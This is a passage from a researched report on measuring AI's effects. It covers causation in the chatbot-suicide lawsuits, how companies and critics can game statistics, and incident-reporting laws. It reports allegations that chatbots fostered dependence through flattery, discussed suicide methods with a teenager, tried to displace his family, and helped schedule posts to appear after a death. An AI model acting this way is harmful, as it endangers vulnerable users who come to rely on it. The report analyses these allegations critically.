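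The condition about prevention is important for chatbots because they may comfort some people in crisis. Suppose a chatbot prevents 100 of the 200 cases that would have occurred per million users, and causes 200 new ones. The totals are still 200 cases without it and 300 with it, but the chatbot now causes two-thirds of the 300, which puts every claimant above the 50% threshold. So for a fixed overall rise in risk, a company that argues its product has also saved lives makes each claim against it more plausible.

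#### Evidence about the person

Claimants can refine the group figure with facts about their own case. In the example with a probability of one third, the odds of causation are 1 to 2. If a feature of the chat log is four times as common in cases the AI caused as in other cases, finding it raises the odds to 4 to 2, a probability of 67%. Finding a feature that is half as common in cases the AI caused lowers the odds to 1 to 4, or 20%.

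Nobody has measured these multipliers for chatbots and suicide. There is also no reliable RR to start from, because trials are too small to include such deaths and usage data show distress but not its cause. Juries will have to rely on experts' judgment and on what the evidence suggests happened to the particular person.

### The lawsuits over chatbots and deaths

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose service lets people talk to AI characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleges that he became addicted to the service and emotionally attached to one of its chatbots, as Thubron reports in *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. In 2025 a federal judge let nearly all her claims proceed against both companies and Character.AI's founders, according to *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*,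 a statement by the Center for Humane Technology, which supports her. The ruling did not decide whether the chatbot caused his death, and no jury will, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and several similar ones.

The suits against OpenAI are ongoing. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, filed one of the first in August 2025. In February 2026 a judge ordered that one court manage 12 suits together, as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). By December, Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco had 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some of the claimants are suing over harm to themselves and say that ChatGPT made them delusional. Courthouse News's *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal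 suit over a murder-suicide is proceeding alongside a state case about the same events.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general did so in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the eight states' main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. States can often prove deception without proving that it injured any particular person, so these suits may succeed or fail without resolving causation in the families' cases. On 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, it was still an open question whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible for the deaths.

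#### What the families offer as proof

Chat logs are the most distinctive evidence, because few deaths leave such a detailed record of what was said to the person who died. In the Raine case, the *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with Adam by January 2025, and that it tried to displace his family. It quotes a reply in which ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see. But a log covers only the chat, and it can't show what Adam would have done if the replies had been better.

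In a memorandum to the Superior Court of California, lawyers for seven of the claimants also allege that ChatGPT was designed to make users dependent by remembering intimate details, imitating human empathy, flattering them and being constantly available. The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports the claim that design choices can make users attached, but it found no average harm to emotional health and could not have detected a rare effect on suicide.

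Timing is weaker evidence. According to the memorandum, the first eight cases all involve the model GPT-4o and harms that arose in or after April 2025, which is what we would expect if the model had become more dangerous that spring. But the memorandum also reports that ChatGPT gained more than 200 million weekly users between March and August 2025, so more users would have died in that period whatever the model did. Lawyers also chose which cases to file and may have looked for similar ones.

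In a more recent case, lawyers have tried to rule out other causes. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. They say that he was healthy and had no history of mental health problems, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. Ruling out these causes makes ChatGPT a more likely cause only if the list is complete, and parents and police may not know what was troubling a teenager.

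The case also shows that evidence of influence can fall short of evidence of causation. Mathias wrote on the back of a painting that "the flourishing mind suffers". His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (roughly, living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his sessions with ChatGPT. The match suggests that the chats shaped how he thought. But according to The San Francisco Focal's account of the suit, the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, and he could have picked up some of the vocabulary from that book. The more serious allegations are that he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself and it did not end the conversation, and that it later helped him schedule posts to appear after his death. If these are true, there were particular moments when a safer model might have acted differently.

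His father also said that Mathias would not have used ChatGPT if he had known there was a risk. This is a but-for claim about a missing warning, and no one can confirm it from a chat log.

#### How OpenAI replies

OpenAI argues that Adam Raine's full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says he told the chatbot that he had been having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

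When a chatbot user dies by suicide, a history of suicidal thoughts makes it more likely that he would have died even without the chatbot. It doesn't prove that he would have, because most people with such thoughts do not kill themselves, and a chatbot may be most dangerous to those who already have them. Courts also generally don't excuse defendants because the person they injured was unusually vulnerable, so prior illness is not a defence if he would have lived without the defendant's conduct.

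ChatGPT's 100 directions to seek help are evidence that it did not simply encourage him, but they also suggest that it repeatedly detected the danger. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline without stopping it. A jury would need to consider whether a stronger step, such as ending the conversation or alerting his parents, would have saved him when repeated advice did not.

In its filing, OpenAI also blamed misuse, citing its terms of use. Misuse is a stronger defence when the company could not have expected it. A company can fairly easily foresee a distressed teenager getting round a safeguard, though he may still bear some of the responsibility.

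OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If so, the families could not use strict product liability, which does not require them to prove that OpenAI was careless. Tech Justice Law reads the Garcia ruling as treating Character.AI's model as a product, but *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service. The families must prove causation either way, and the same article predicts that causation will decide the negligence and wrongful-death claims.

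#### Easier and harder cases

Causation is easier to prove when the steps from the AI's answer to the injury are physical. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off her anti-seizure medicine, and that she then died. If the records show that she followed the schedule and died of a seizure, medical knowledge establishes most of the causal link. Her parents would still have to show that she would not have stopped the medicine on her own.

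The litigation against social media companies is the nearest guide to how juries will treat psychological harm. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that verdicts in New Mexico and California in March 2026 found such companies liable for harms to minors. Plaintiffs can evidently win even when it is uncertain whether the harm would have happened without the product. The parties in these cases still contest other possible causes. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports a dispute over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Such evidence could show that a teenager would have become ill anyway, or it could lead jurors to blame the family for harm that the product made worse.

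### When several parties were each necessary

An injury can have more than one but-for cause. Suppose a developer trains a model that sometimes encourages self-harm, another company builds a companion app on it without adding a filter, and a user ignores the app's warnings and dies. Suppose also that the user would have lived if any one of the three had acted differently. Each is then a but-for cause of the whole death.

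If 90 deaths happened this way, each party could have prevented all 90, so the three figures would add up to 270. For competing chatbots, the separate figures add up to too little. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result, would assign each party a third of the blame because all three were equally necessary, regardless of which of them was careless.

Courts therefore divide blame mainly by fault, considering what each party knew, what it could have done and what it had a duty to do. California juries usually express this as percentages. Suppose a jury assigns 30% to the developer, 50% to the app builder and 20% to the user, and the family's losses are $1 million in income and $4 million for the loss of companionship. The court deducts the user's 20%, which leaves $800,000 for income and $3.2 million for companionship. In a negligence case, each company generally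 owes only its own percentage of the companionship loss, but either can be made to pay the full $800,000 for income. The developer would normally pay $1.5 million in total. If the app builder were bankrupt, the developer would pay $1.2 million for companionship and all $800,000 for income, or $2 million. Under strict product liability, each company that supplied the same defective product can generally be made to pay the full award.

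A company can also deny that it belongs among the causes at all. Thubron reports that Google called itself "entirely separate" from Character.AI.

Blame is harder to divide when the user commits a crime. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University planned, and that it had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Edelson, a law firm for families suing over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, alleges that about 12 OpenAI employees saw an imminent risk in the killer's messages months earlier, and that the company banned the account without telling the police. If so, OpenAI's share of the fault could be larger, but the families would still have to show that the police would have acted on a report and stopped the attack.

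The but-for test can also fail when either of two causes would have been enough alone. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither passes the test, so courts make an exception and treat both as causes. A chatbot company might similarly argue that a user would have got the same fatal advice from a rival's product an hour later. But only one chatbot gave the advice, and courts generally hold the party whose act did the damage responsible, even if another would soon have done the same.

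## How the measurements can be gamed

Measurements of AI's effects often come from groups with an interest in the answer, including AI companies, their competitors, campaigners and employers. These groups seldom need to invent data to mislead. Every measurement involves choosing a comparison, an outcome, a definition and a denominator, and those choices can mislead even when each looks reasonable.

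A misleading result doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead. Researchers may choose a weak comparison because it costs less to run, or check a disappointing result for errors more carefully than a pleasing one. Proving manipulation takes other evidence, such as messages about what to hide or a plan that changed after someone saw the data. Most safeguards work without such evidence because they restrict honest and dishonest researchers alike.

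### Weak comparisons and convenient outcomes

The easiest way to make a product look useful is to compare it with something poor. For example, the online retailer's chatbot showed a bigger and clearer gain over no service than over human agents. The retailer's study reported both results, but an advertiser could quote only the comparison with no service. A weak comparison can also make AI look more dangerous. In one of the biology studies, novices with AI outscored experts, but the experts had far less time per question.

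Even a comparison with the best rival can be unfair. Suppose a company's coding assistant solves 70% of test problems at its highest setting, while a rival's solves 60% at its default setting and 72% at its highest. The company can report a 10-point lead by testing the rival at its default setting, although its own assistant is 2 points behind when both run at their highest. To prevent this, researchers can name the alternative that users would most likely choose and give it the same time, budget and settings. Someone outside the company should approve the choice, because announcing a comparison in advance doesn't stop the company from choosing a weak one.

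Researchers can also measure many outcomes and report the one that improved. If a product has no effect and a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

Pre-registration makes this easy to spot, because readers can check which outcome the researchers chose in advance as the most important. The second Penda trial had named treatment failure, so the researchers could not present its better ratings for clinicians' records as the main result. But a company can still pre-register an easy intermediate measure, or several outcomes, and promote the one that improves. Pre-registration also offers less protection when the data already exist. A company can look through its usage logs first and then register an analysis it knows will succeed, and outsiders have no way to tell.

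### Counting outputs as benefits

An AI system can produce a great deal without doing much good. Since April 2026, Anthropic has run Project Glasswing, which uses its models to find security flaws in important software. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source software as of 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 | Whether they are real |
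| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 | Whether the rest are as good |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 | Whether they were already known or are worth fixing |
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 | Whether they are all real, since many reports skipped outside review |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 | Whether users installed the patch, and whether attackers would have used the flaw |

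The first number is 60 times the last, and even the last counts patches rather than attacks prevented. Anthropic calls patches a more reliable sign of impact than confirmed flaws, but a slow one because patches take time to write.

Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2% is 6,009 divided by 6,376. It covers only the sixth of candidates that the firms reviewed, and it includes real flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers don't plan to fix. The maintainers who receive the reports can reject a much larger share. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had nine still to assess, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). One project can't establish the overall error rate, but a count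 of flaws found omits the time maintainers spend on false reports.

#### The critics' numbers

VulnCheck, a security firm, reviewed the ledger in which Anthropic records the status of its findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck compared the 217 with all 37,966 candidate flaws, which gives a fix rate of about 0.6%, and said this looked like "a staggering failure".

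But maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also notes that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 patches, including patches from maintainers who never replied to the report. Dividing 629 by the 5,087 reported flaws gives a fix rate of about 12%, some twenty times higher.

The choice of count matters even more for the trend. Between September and November, VulnCheck found only 15 additional fixes, while the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208. The counts already differed in September, when *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted that the dashboard counted 421 patches and the ledger marked 202 flaws as fixed. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest, because it sells data about software flaws, but that doesn't show that this is why it chose the lower count. Neither count includes flaws that partners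 such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software.

VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery it could credit to Anthropic. It took this as a sign that the flaws were of little use to attackers. But attacks would also be rare if maintainers had patched the flaws in time, so a low figure could mean either that the programme was useless or that it succeeded.

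A randomized rollout could help. Human review limits how fast the programme can go. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates. Since some projects have to wait anyway, Anthropic could choose at random which go first and compare later attacks on the two groups. Attacks on any one project are rare, so the trial would need a very large number of projects.

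### Changing how the measurement works

Anthropic's estimate that Claude saves 80% of the time on a task relied on Claude to estimate how long the task would take without AI. There is no evidence that Claude's estimates are biased in Anthropic's favour, but a company can make its product appear to improve by upgrading the model that produces them. Suppose the old model estimates that a set of tasks would take 90 minutes without AI and the new one estimates 120, while users still take 18 minutes with AI. The estimated saving rises from 80% to 85%, and the estimated speed-up from 5 times to 6.7 times.

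Having the new judge score the old conversations would show how much of a change in the results came from switching judges. Using a judge from another company removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but that judge may still overestimate the time AI saved, as OpenAI's GPT-5 probably did when METR used it to judge work done with Claude Code. Timing people who do some of the tasks without AI would be a better check, but an expensive one.

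A change of definition can similarly make a harm appear to shrink. Suppose a company finds that 0.15% of its users show signs of distress, then adopts a narrower definition and reports 0.10% a year later. It seems to have cut the problem by a third. Running both definitions in both years could show the opposite (the figures are invented):

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 0.15% | 0.16% |
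| New definition | 0.09% | 0.10% |

Distress rose under both definitions. Companies can therefore keep the same definition for several reports and, when they have to change it, publish overlapping series like these. They need to plan for this, because privacy rules may require them to delete the old conversations before anyone thinks to reanalyse them.

Keeping a definition fixed can also hide harm. If teenagers adopt new slang for self-harm, a classifier that never changes will miss more cases each year, and the harm will appear to fall. Two overlapping series that use different definitions can both miss the same cases, and comparing them doesn't show which definition is better.

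Three totals on Anthropic's flaw dashboard, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers, were lower in November than in October because the company had corrected its counts. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic had found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them, along with some findings it had withdrawn. To measure growth over the month, readers would need October's totals with the same exclusions.

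Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding, a kind of digital fingerprint, before it reveals the details. Anyone can later check that the details match the hash, so the company can't rewrite a finding without being noticed. But the company could still have misjudged the finding's importance from the start.

### Choosing the denominator

If 1.2 million of a chatbot's 800 million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, the rate is

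1.2 million / 800 million = 0.15%

Now suppose that another 800 million people join and none of them shows such signs. The rate becomes

1.2 million / 1,600 million = 0.075%

The rate has halved, but the same 1.2 million people are in distress and nobody is better off. This happens whenever a product spreads from heavy users to occasional ones, even if the company doesn't intend it.

If a company publishes the number of people affected alongside the rate, readers can see when newcomers have diluted the rate. The company can also prevent this by following a fixed group, such as everyone who used the product in January. But people leave the group over time, and if those who are doing badly leave first, the rate will fall anyway.

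Critics can choose a misleading period. Multiplying a weekly count of 1.2 million people by 52 gives 62.4 million a year, which is right only if different people show signs of distress every week. If the same people show them every week, the yearly figure is still 1.2 million. The actual number is between the two, and finding it requires a count of distinct users over the whole year.

### Inflating a harm

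Duplicate reports can inflate the count of a harm. The review of news stories about chatbots and mental illness appears to have counted articles instead of people. This looks like a mistake, but a campaigner could do it on purpose. Giving each person a single identifier prevents it if the reports contain enough detail to show which ones describe the same person.

Selected cases can mislead readers even when every one of them is true. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. Among 800 million chatbot users, about 80,000 would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect. If one in 20 of them had discussed suicide with a chatbot, there would be 4,000 distressing chat logs. A lawyer or journalist could publish the worst 50, and readers might easily conclude that chatbots had caused an epidemic. The logs might reveal dangerous replies worth fixing, but the number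 of logs would not show that chatbots had raised the suicide rate.

Investigators can reduce this bias by stating their search rule in advance, including every case that fits it, and reporting the number of cases they would expect without AI (the base rate). But the base rate can also make a real harm look trivial. If chatbots raised deaths among these users by 1%, another 800 people would die each year, yet a company could truthfully say that the total was close to normal.

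### Layoffs blamed on AI

Employers may have a reason to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts, because investors tend to prefer hearing about new technology to hearing about weak sales. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) gives figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements. By August 2026, the firm had linked more than 180,000 job cuts to AI since May 2023, 112,000 of them in 2026. Such counts depend heavily on the reasons employers give for the cuts.

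Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for job cuts that have other causes. Qantas, the Australian airline, announced it would cut 850 jobs and move some office work overseas as part of an AI-based overhaul. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reports that a union accused the airline of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". The accusation doesn't establish why Qantas made the cuts, and AI and the move overseas could both be real causes. Suppose 600 of the jobs go to people abroad and software does the work of the other 250. AI would then have replaced at most 250 workers, unless it also made moving the other 600 jobs practical.

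National statistics can't show how many of these cuts AI caused. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment. But the 112,000 jobs cut are less than 0.1% of the 148 million US jobs that OpenAI analysed in *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), so even if AI caused all of the cuts, the effect would probably be too small to see in national statistics.

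Better evidence would have to come from the companies. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast want employers to specify in their plans which work AI changes. Outsiders could then check whether a company later hired people elsewhere to do that work, but they still couldn't tell whether it would have cut the jobs anyway.

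### Data that nobody else can check

In November 2024, a PhD student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper reported that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. No journal had published it, but economists discussed it widely.

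Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists who were thanked in a footnote of the paper, came to doubt the research and told the university. After a confidential review, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT had told the author to request the paper's withdrawal, and when the author did not, it asked the website hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn.

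MIT referred to misconduct but, citing student privacy law, did not disclose what the review had found. The public record therefore gives good reason to disregard the paper's figures but doesn't explain what was wrong with them. Without those figures, the paper is not evidence that AI helps scientists or that it fails to help them.

Pre-registration would not have solved this problem, since anyone can register a study and later supply unreliable data. Rerunning the author's calculations might not have helped either, because false data can be internally consistent. An independent researcher would have to confirm with the company that the events took place and get the records directly from it. Another team could also repeat the study at a different company.

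Outside replication is slow, however. MIT's statement came six months after the paper, which by then had influenced projections of AI's effect on science. A failed replication can be hard to interpret, because the second study may use a newer model or different workers. Replication can also repeat an error if both teams rely on the same weak comparison or faulty classifier.

### Studies that never appear

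Suppose a company runs five equally good trials of a product, which find effects of +4, +2, 0, −2 and −4 points. The average effect is zero. If the company publishes only the two favourable trials, readers will see an average of +3, even though both trials are accurate. Pre-registration would show readers that three trials were missing, but not what they found. Many internal analyses are never registered, so readers would not know that those were missing.

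Whether OpenAI has held back unwelcome findings is disputed. The economist Tom Cunningham left its economic research group in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing rigorous research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarizes a WIRED report. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses, and that at least one other member of the group had left. Cunningham now works at METR, according to Gizmodo.

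OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects but that, because it puts AI into the world, it is "expected to take agency for the outcomes".

In *AI Politics 13*, Saunders describes a later New York Times report in which anonymous sources said that Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's lobbying, had stopped or sidelined several projects. These included studies of AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, and how ChatGPT influences people's choice of career. Lehane told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics", which Saunders interprets as confirming that some research had become a lower priority.

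If these accounts are accurate, people responsible for OpenAI's public image influenced what its researchers studied. That could bias the public record without making any published result false. Nobody outside the company knows what the sidelined studies would have found, and a company may drop a project because it is weak or because it is embarrassing. OpenAI has since published work on sensitive subjects, including which occupations face a risk of automation and, in *Work at the Frontier*, how demand for freelance work is shifting, but readers can't tell from those studies whether it withheld others.

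One remedy is for companies to pay outside researchers regardless of the results and give up any veto over publication. OpenAI's programme for outside economists partly meets these conditions. It offers each project a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for research assistance, and access to usage data (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers design and analyse their studies independently, but they must publish through an agreed OpenAI review process, which covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

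Checking for privacy breaches and factual errors is reasonable. The phrase "appropriate context" is vague enough that a company could use it to delay or soften an unwelcome finding, though there is no evidence that OpenAI has done so. A stricter contract would give the company a few weeks to raise objections and then let the researchers publish regardless. Even then, the company would choose which questions to fund, and researchers who hoped for another grant might avoid questions it didn't want answered.

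## Reporting duties and outside access to company data

Laws in the European Union, California and New York now require AI companies to disclose some information, mostly reports of individual incidents. To estimate how much harm or good a system does, researchers also need to know how many people used it and what would have happened to them without it, but the laws rarely require companies to report either.

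| Duty | Who reports | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | Not in practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes |
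| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same events | State officials | From 2027 |

None of these laws requires anyone to publish the reports. According to Mengesha and colleagues, no other jurisdiction required or encouraged AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

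### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or rank emergency calls. A general-purpose chatbot usually does not count as high-risk.

Article 72 requires suppliers to monitor these systems after sale. They must collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its life to check that it still complies with the Act, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*. But a hiring program could meet every accuracy requirement without anyone learning whether it chose better staff than recruiters would have.

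Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a supplier to report an incident once it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is two days for disrupted infrastructure and 10 days for a death, which the supplier must report even if it only suspects a causal link.

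A supplier has to judge whether its system may have caused harm before it reports, so the number of reports is a poor measure of harm. Suppose two suppliers of software that ranks emergency calls each learn of 50 patients who died after the software gave them a low priority. One supplier suspects that its software caused 30 of the deaths, and the other suspects this of only five. The first supplier's software will look six times as dangerous, although that supplier may only be more candid.

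Suppliers may also miss harms that show up only in totals. If the software raised deaths from 20 to 21 per 1,000 callers, it would have caused about one in every 21 deaths. A supplier that examined the deaths one at a time might not suspect the software in any of them. Monitoring under Article 72 could reveal the extra deaths, but only if the supplier compared these calls with similar calls handled without the software.

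Article 73 is more useful for investigating a single case. The supplier must investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This helps preserve the software version that was running when someone was hurt.

#### The delay

These duties have little practical force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, but those articles bind only suppliers of high-risk systems, and the regulation also delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

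Even then, systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The systems with the longest records of use could therefore be the last covered by the monitoring rules.

The delay is partly due to a shortage of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one, on quality management, had appeared by then. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. It could use the template to ask for exposure counts and comparison groups, but suppliers would not have to use it.

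### General-purpose models

Article 55 is the EU duty that matters most for chatbots today. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, developers must track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. They began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

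Most of the developers concerned have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out how to comply with the Act. The Code includes monitoring after release, but as Mengesha and colleagues point out, neither the Code nor the Act specifies how to analyse the data. Two companies could therefore both follow the Code and produce figures that aren't comparable.

The Commission has also published a reporting template, which makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This may encourage companies to report doubtful cases. Without this assurance, companies being sued by families would have a strong reason to stay quiet.

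The AI Office has broad powers to get data when a company builds a product on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Under the European Union's amending regulation, it can order access to the system, make the company keep records it might otherwise delete, and appoint outside auditors. It can use what it collects only to enforce the AI Act. It must publish its decisions against companies, but not the underlying data. The office could therefore obtain nearly everything it needs to calculate a rate of harm, while outside researchers might have no way to check the result.

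### American laws

The two state laws cover much less. They are aimed at catastrophes, stolen models and systems that escape their developers' control, so a single suicide after conversations with a chatbot would normally fall outside both. They may give early warning of a disaster, but they will provide little information about everyday harm and do not cover benefits.

Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The evaluators might be able to see how released models affect users if the final law gave them access to usage data as well as to the models.

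### Comparing past incidents with the duties

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz), published in May 2026, examined whether companies already do what such rules require. The researchers started with 1,365 entries in the AI Incident Database and removed older incidents, scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases of little relevance, which left 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They then used automated keyword searches and each entry's recorded details to look for signs of compliance with nine provisions from the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary US framework.

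In 77.1% of the incidents, there was no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes. Of the incidents where Article 73 would have been relevant, 82.9% showed no sign of a report to the authorities. Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents themselves, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the rest. The system was withdrawn or suspended in 57.5% of cases, but usually after the harm had occurred.

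Articles 72 and 73 did not yet apply to these incidents, so the 77.1% is not a rate of lawbreaking. The figure is also based on press reports. A news story about a faulty hiring program seldom describes the supplier's internal checks, so a keyword search would often miss monitoring that took place. Mumtaz and colleagues did not test their coding against experts' judgments.

The study's most striking comparison is partly circular. Companies showed at least partial compliance with Article 72 in 87.5% of the incidents they had detected themselves, and in 5.3% of the others. But the study used how an incident was discovered as one sign of whether the company was monitoring its system, so incidents that companies detected were bound to score better. The database also probably omits many problems that companies found and fixed in private. The study is stronger evidence that outsiders can't tell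 from public records whether a company monitors its systems than it is evidence that most companies fail to monitor them.

### Routes to independent measurement

#### Access for researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers apply for data from very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and study risks to society, such as harm to minors or public health.

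Whether this applies to chatbots depends on how the Commission classifies them. AI answers inside a designated search engine are covered. A separate chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it too, which requires it to be large enough and to count as a platform or a search engine. A chatbot that searches the web might qualify as a search engine. A companion app that only holds private conversations fits neither definition well, although it may be the kind of product researchers most want to study.

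Access to company data would give researchers exposure counts and perhaps the dates on which different users received a new feature. Researchers could treat the differences in those dates as a natural experiment, but access would not let them assign the feature at random.

#### Trials by government institutes

Government institutes can run randomized trials without a company's permission if they use openly available models, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in the trial of relationship-seeking chatbots. But to measure how a commercial product affects people who have used it for a year, an institute would need the company to cooperate or a law requiring it to.

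#### Third-party assurance

Outside assessors can check how a company builds and monitors an AI system, which Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) call assurance in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They use "audit" for an examination of a system's results after release, while assurance also covers the process that produced those results and can begin during development. Their method includes interviews with everyone from managers to affected communities, and a scoring grid for each stage of the work. They tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a tool that allocates housing assistance at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about the method.

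Kim and colleagues do not try to show that a better process leads to better outcomes, so a good score is not evidence that a system helps people. Assessors could still help with measurement by checking that a company's logs are complete, that it assigned users at random, and that its published figures match its records.

#### Reports from the public

Public reporting channels need the least cooperation. Dai and colleagues say that the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a charity could run one. A charity might collect reports from people whose loan applications a bank's software had refused, and notice that financially healthy Black applicants were reporting refusals unusually often. A hospital might learn from its staff that an AI note-taker makes mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule.

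Reports can also reveal new uses. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis showing that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support on a ChatGPT forum grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Anyone watching the forum could have spotted this almost at once. But finding out how common such use was, or whether the new model caused the growth, would have required data that only OpenAI had.

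### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Privacy is the best reason for limiting access, because people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. But it is a much weaker reason for withholding counts than for withholding conversations. A company can publish the number of teenage users each month without revealing anything about any of them, as long as it combines groups small enough for someone to guess who is in them. Researchers who need the conversations can analyze them on the company's or a regulator's computers and take away only totals.

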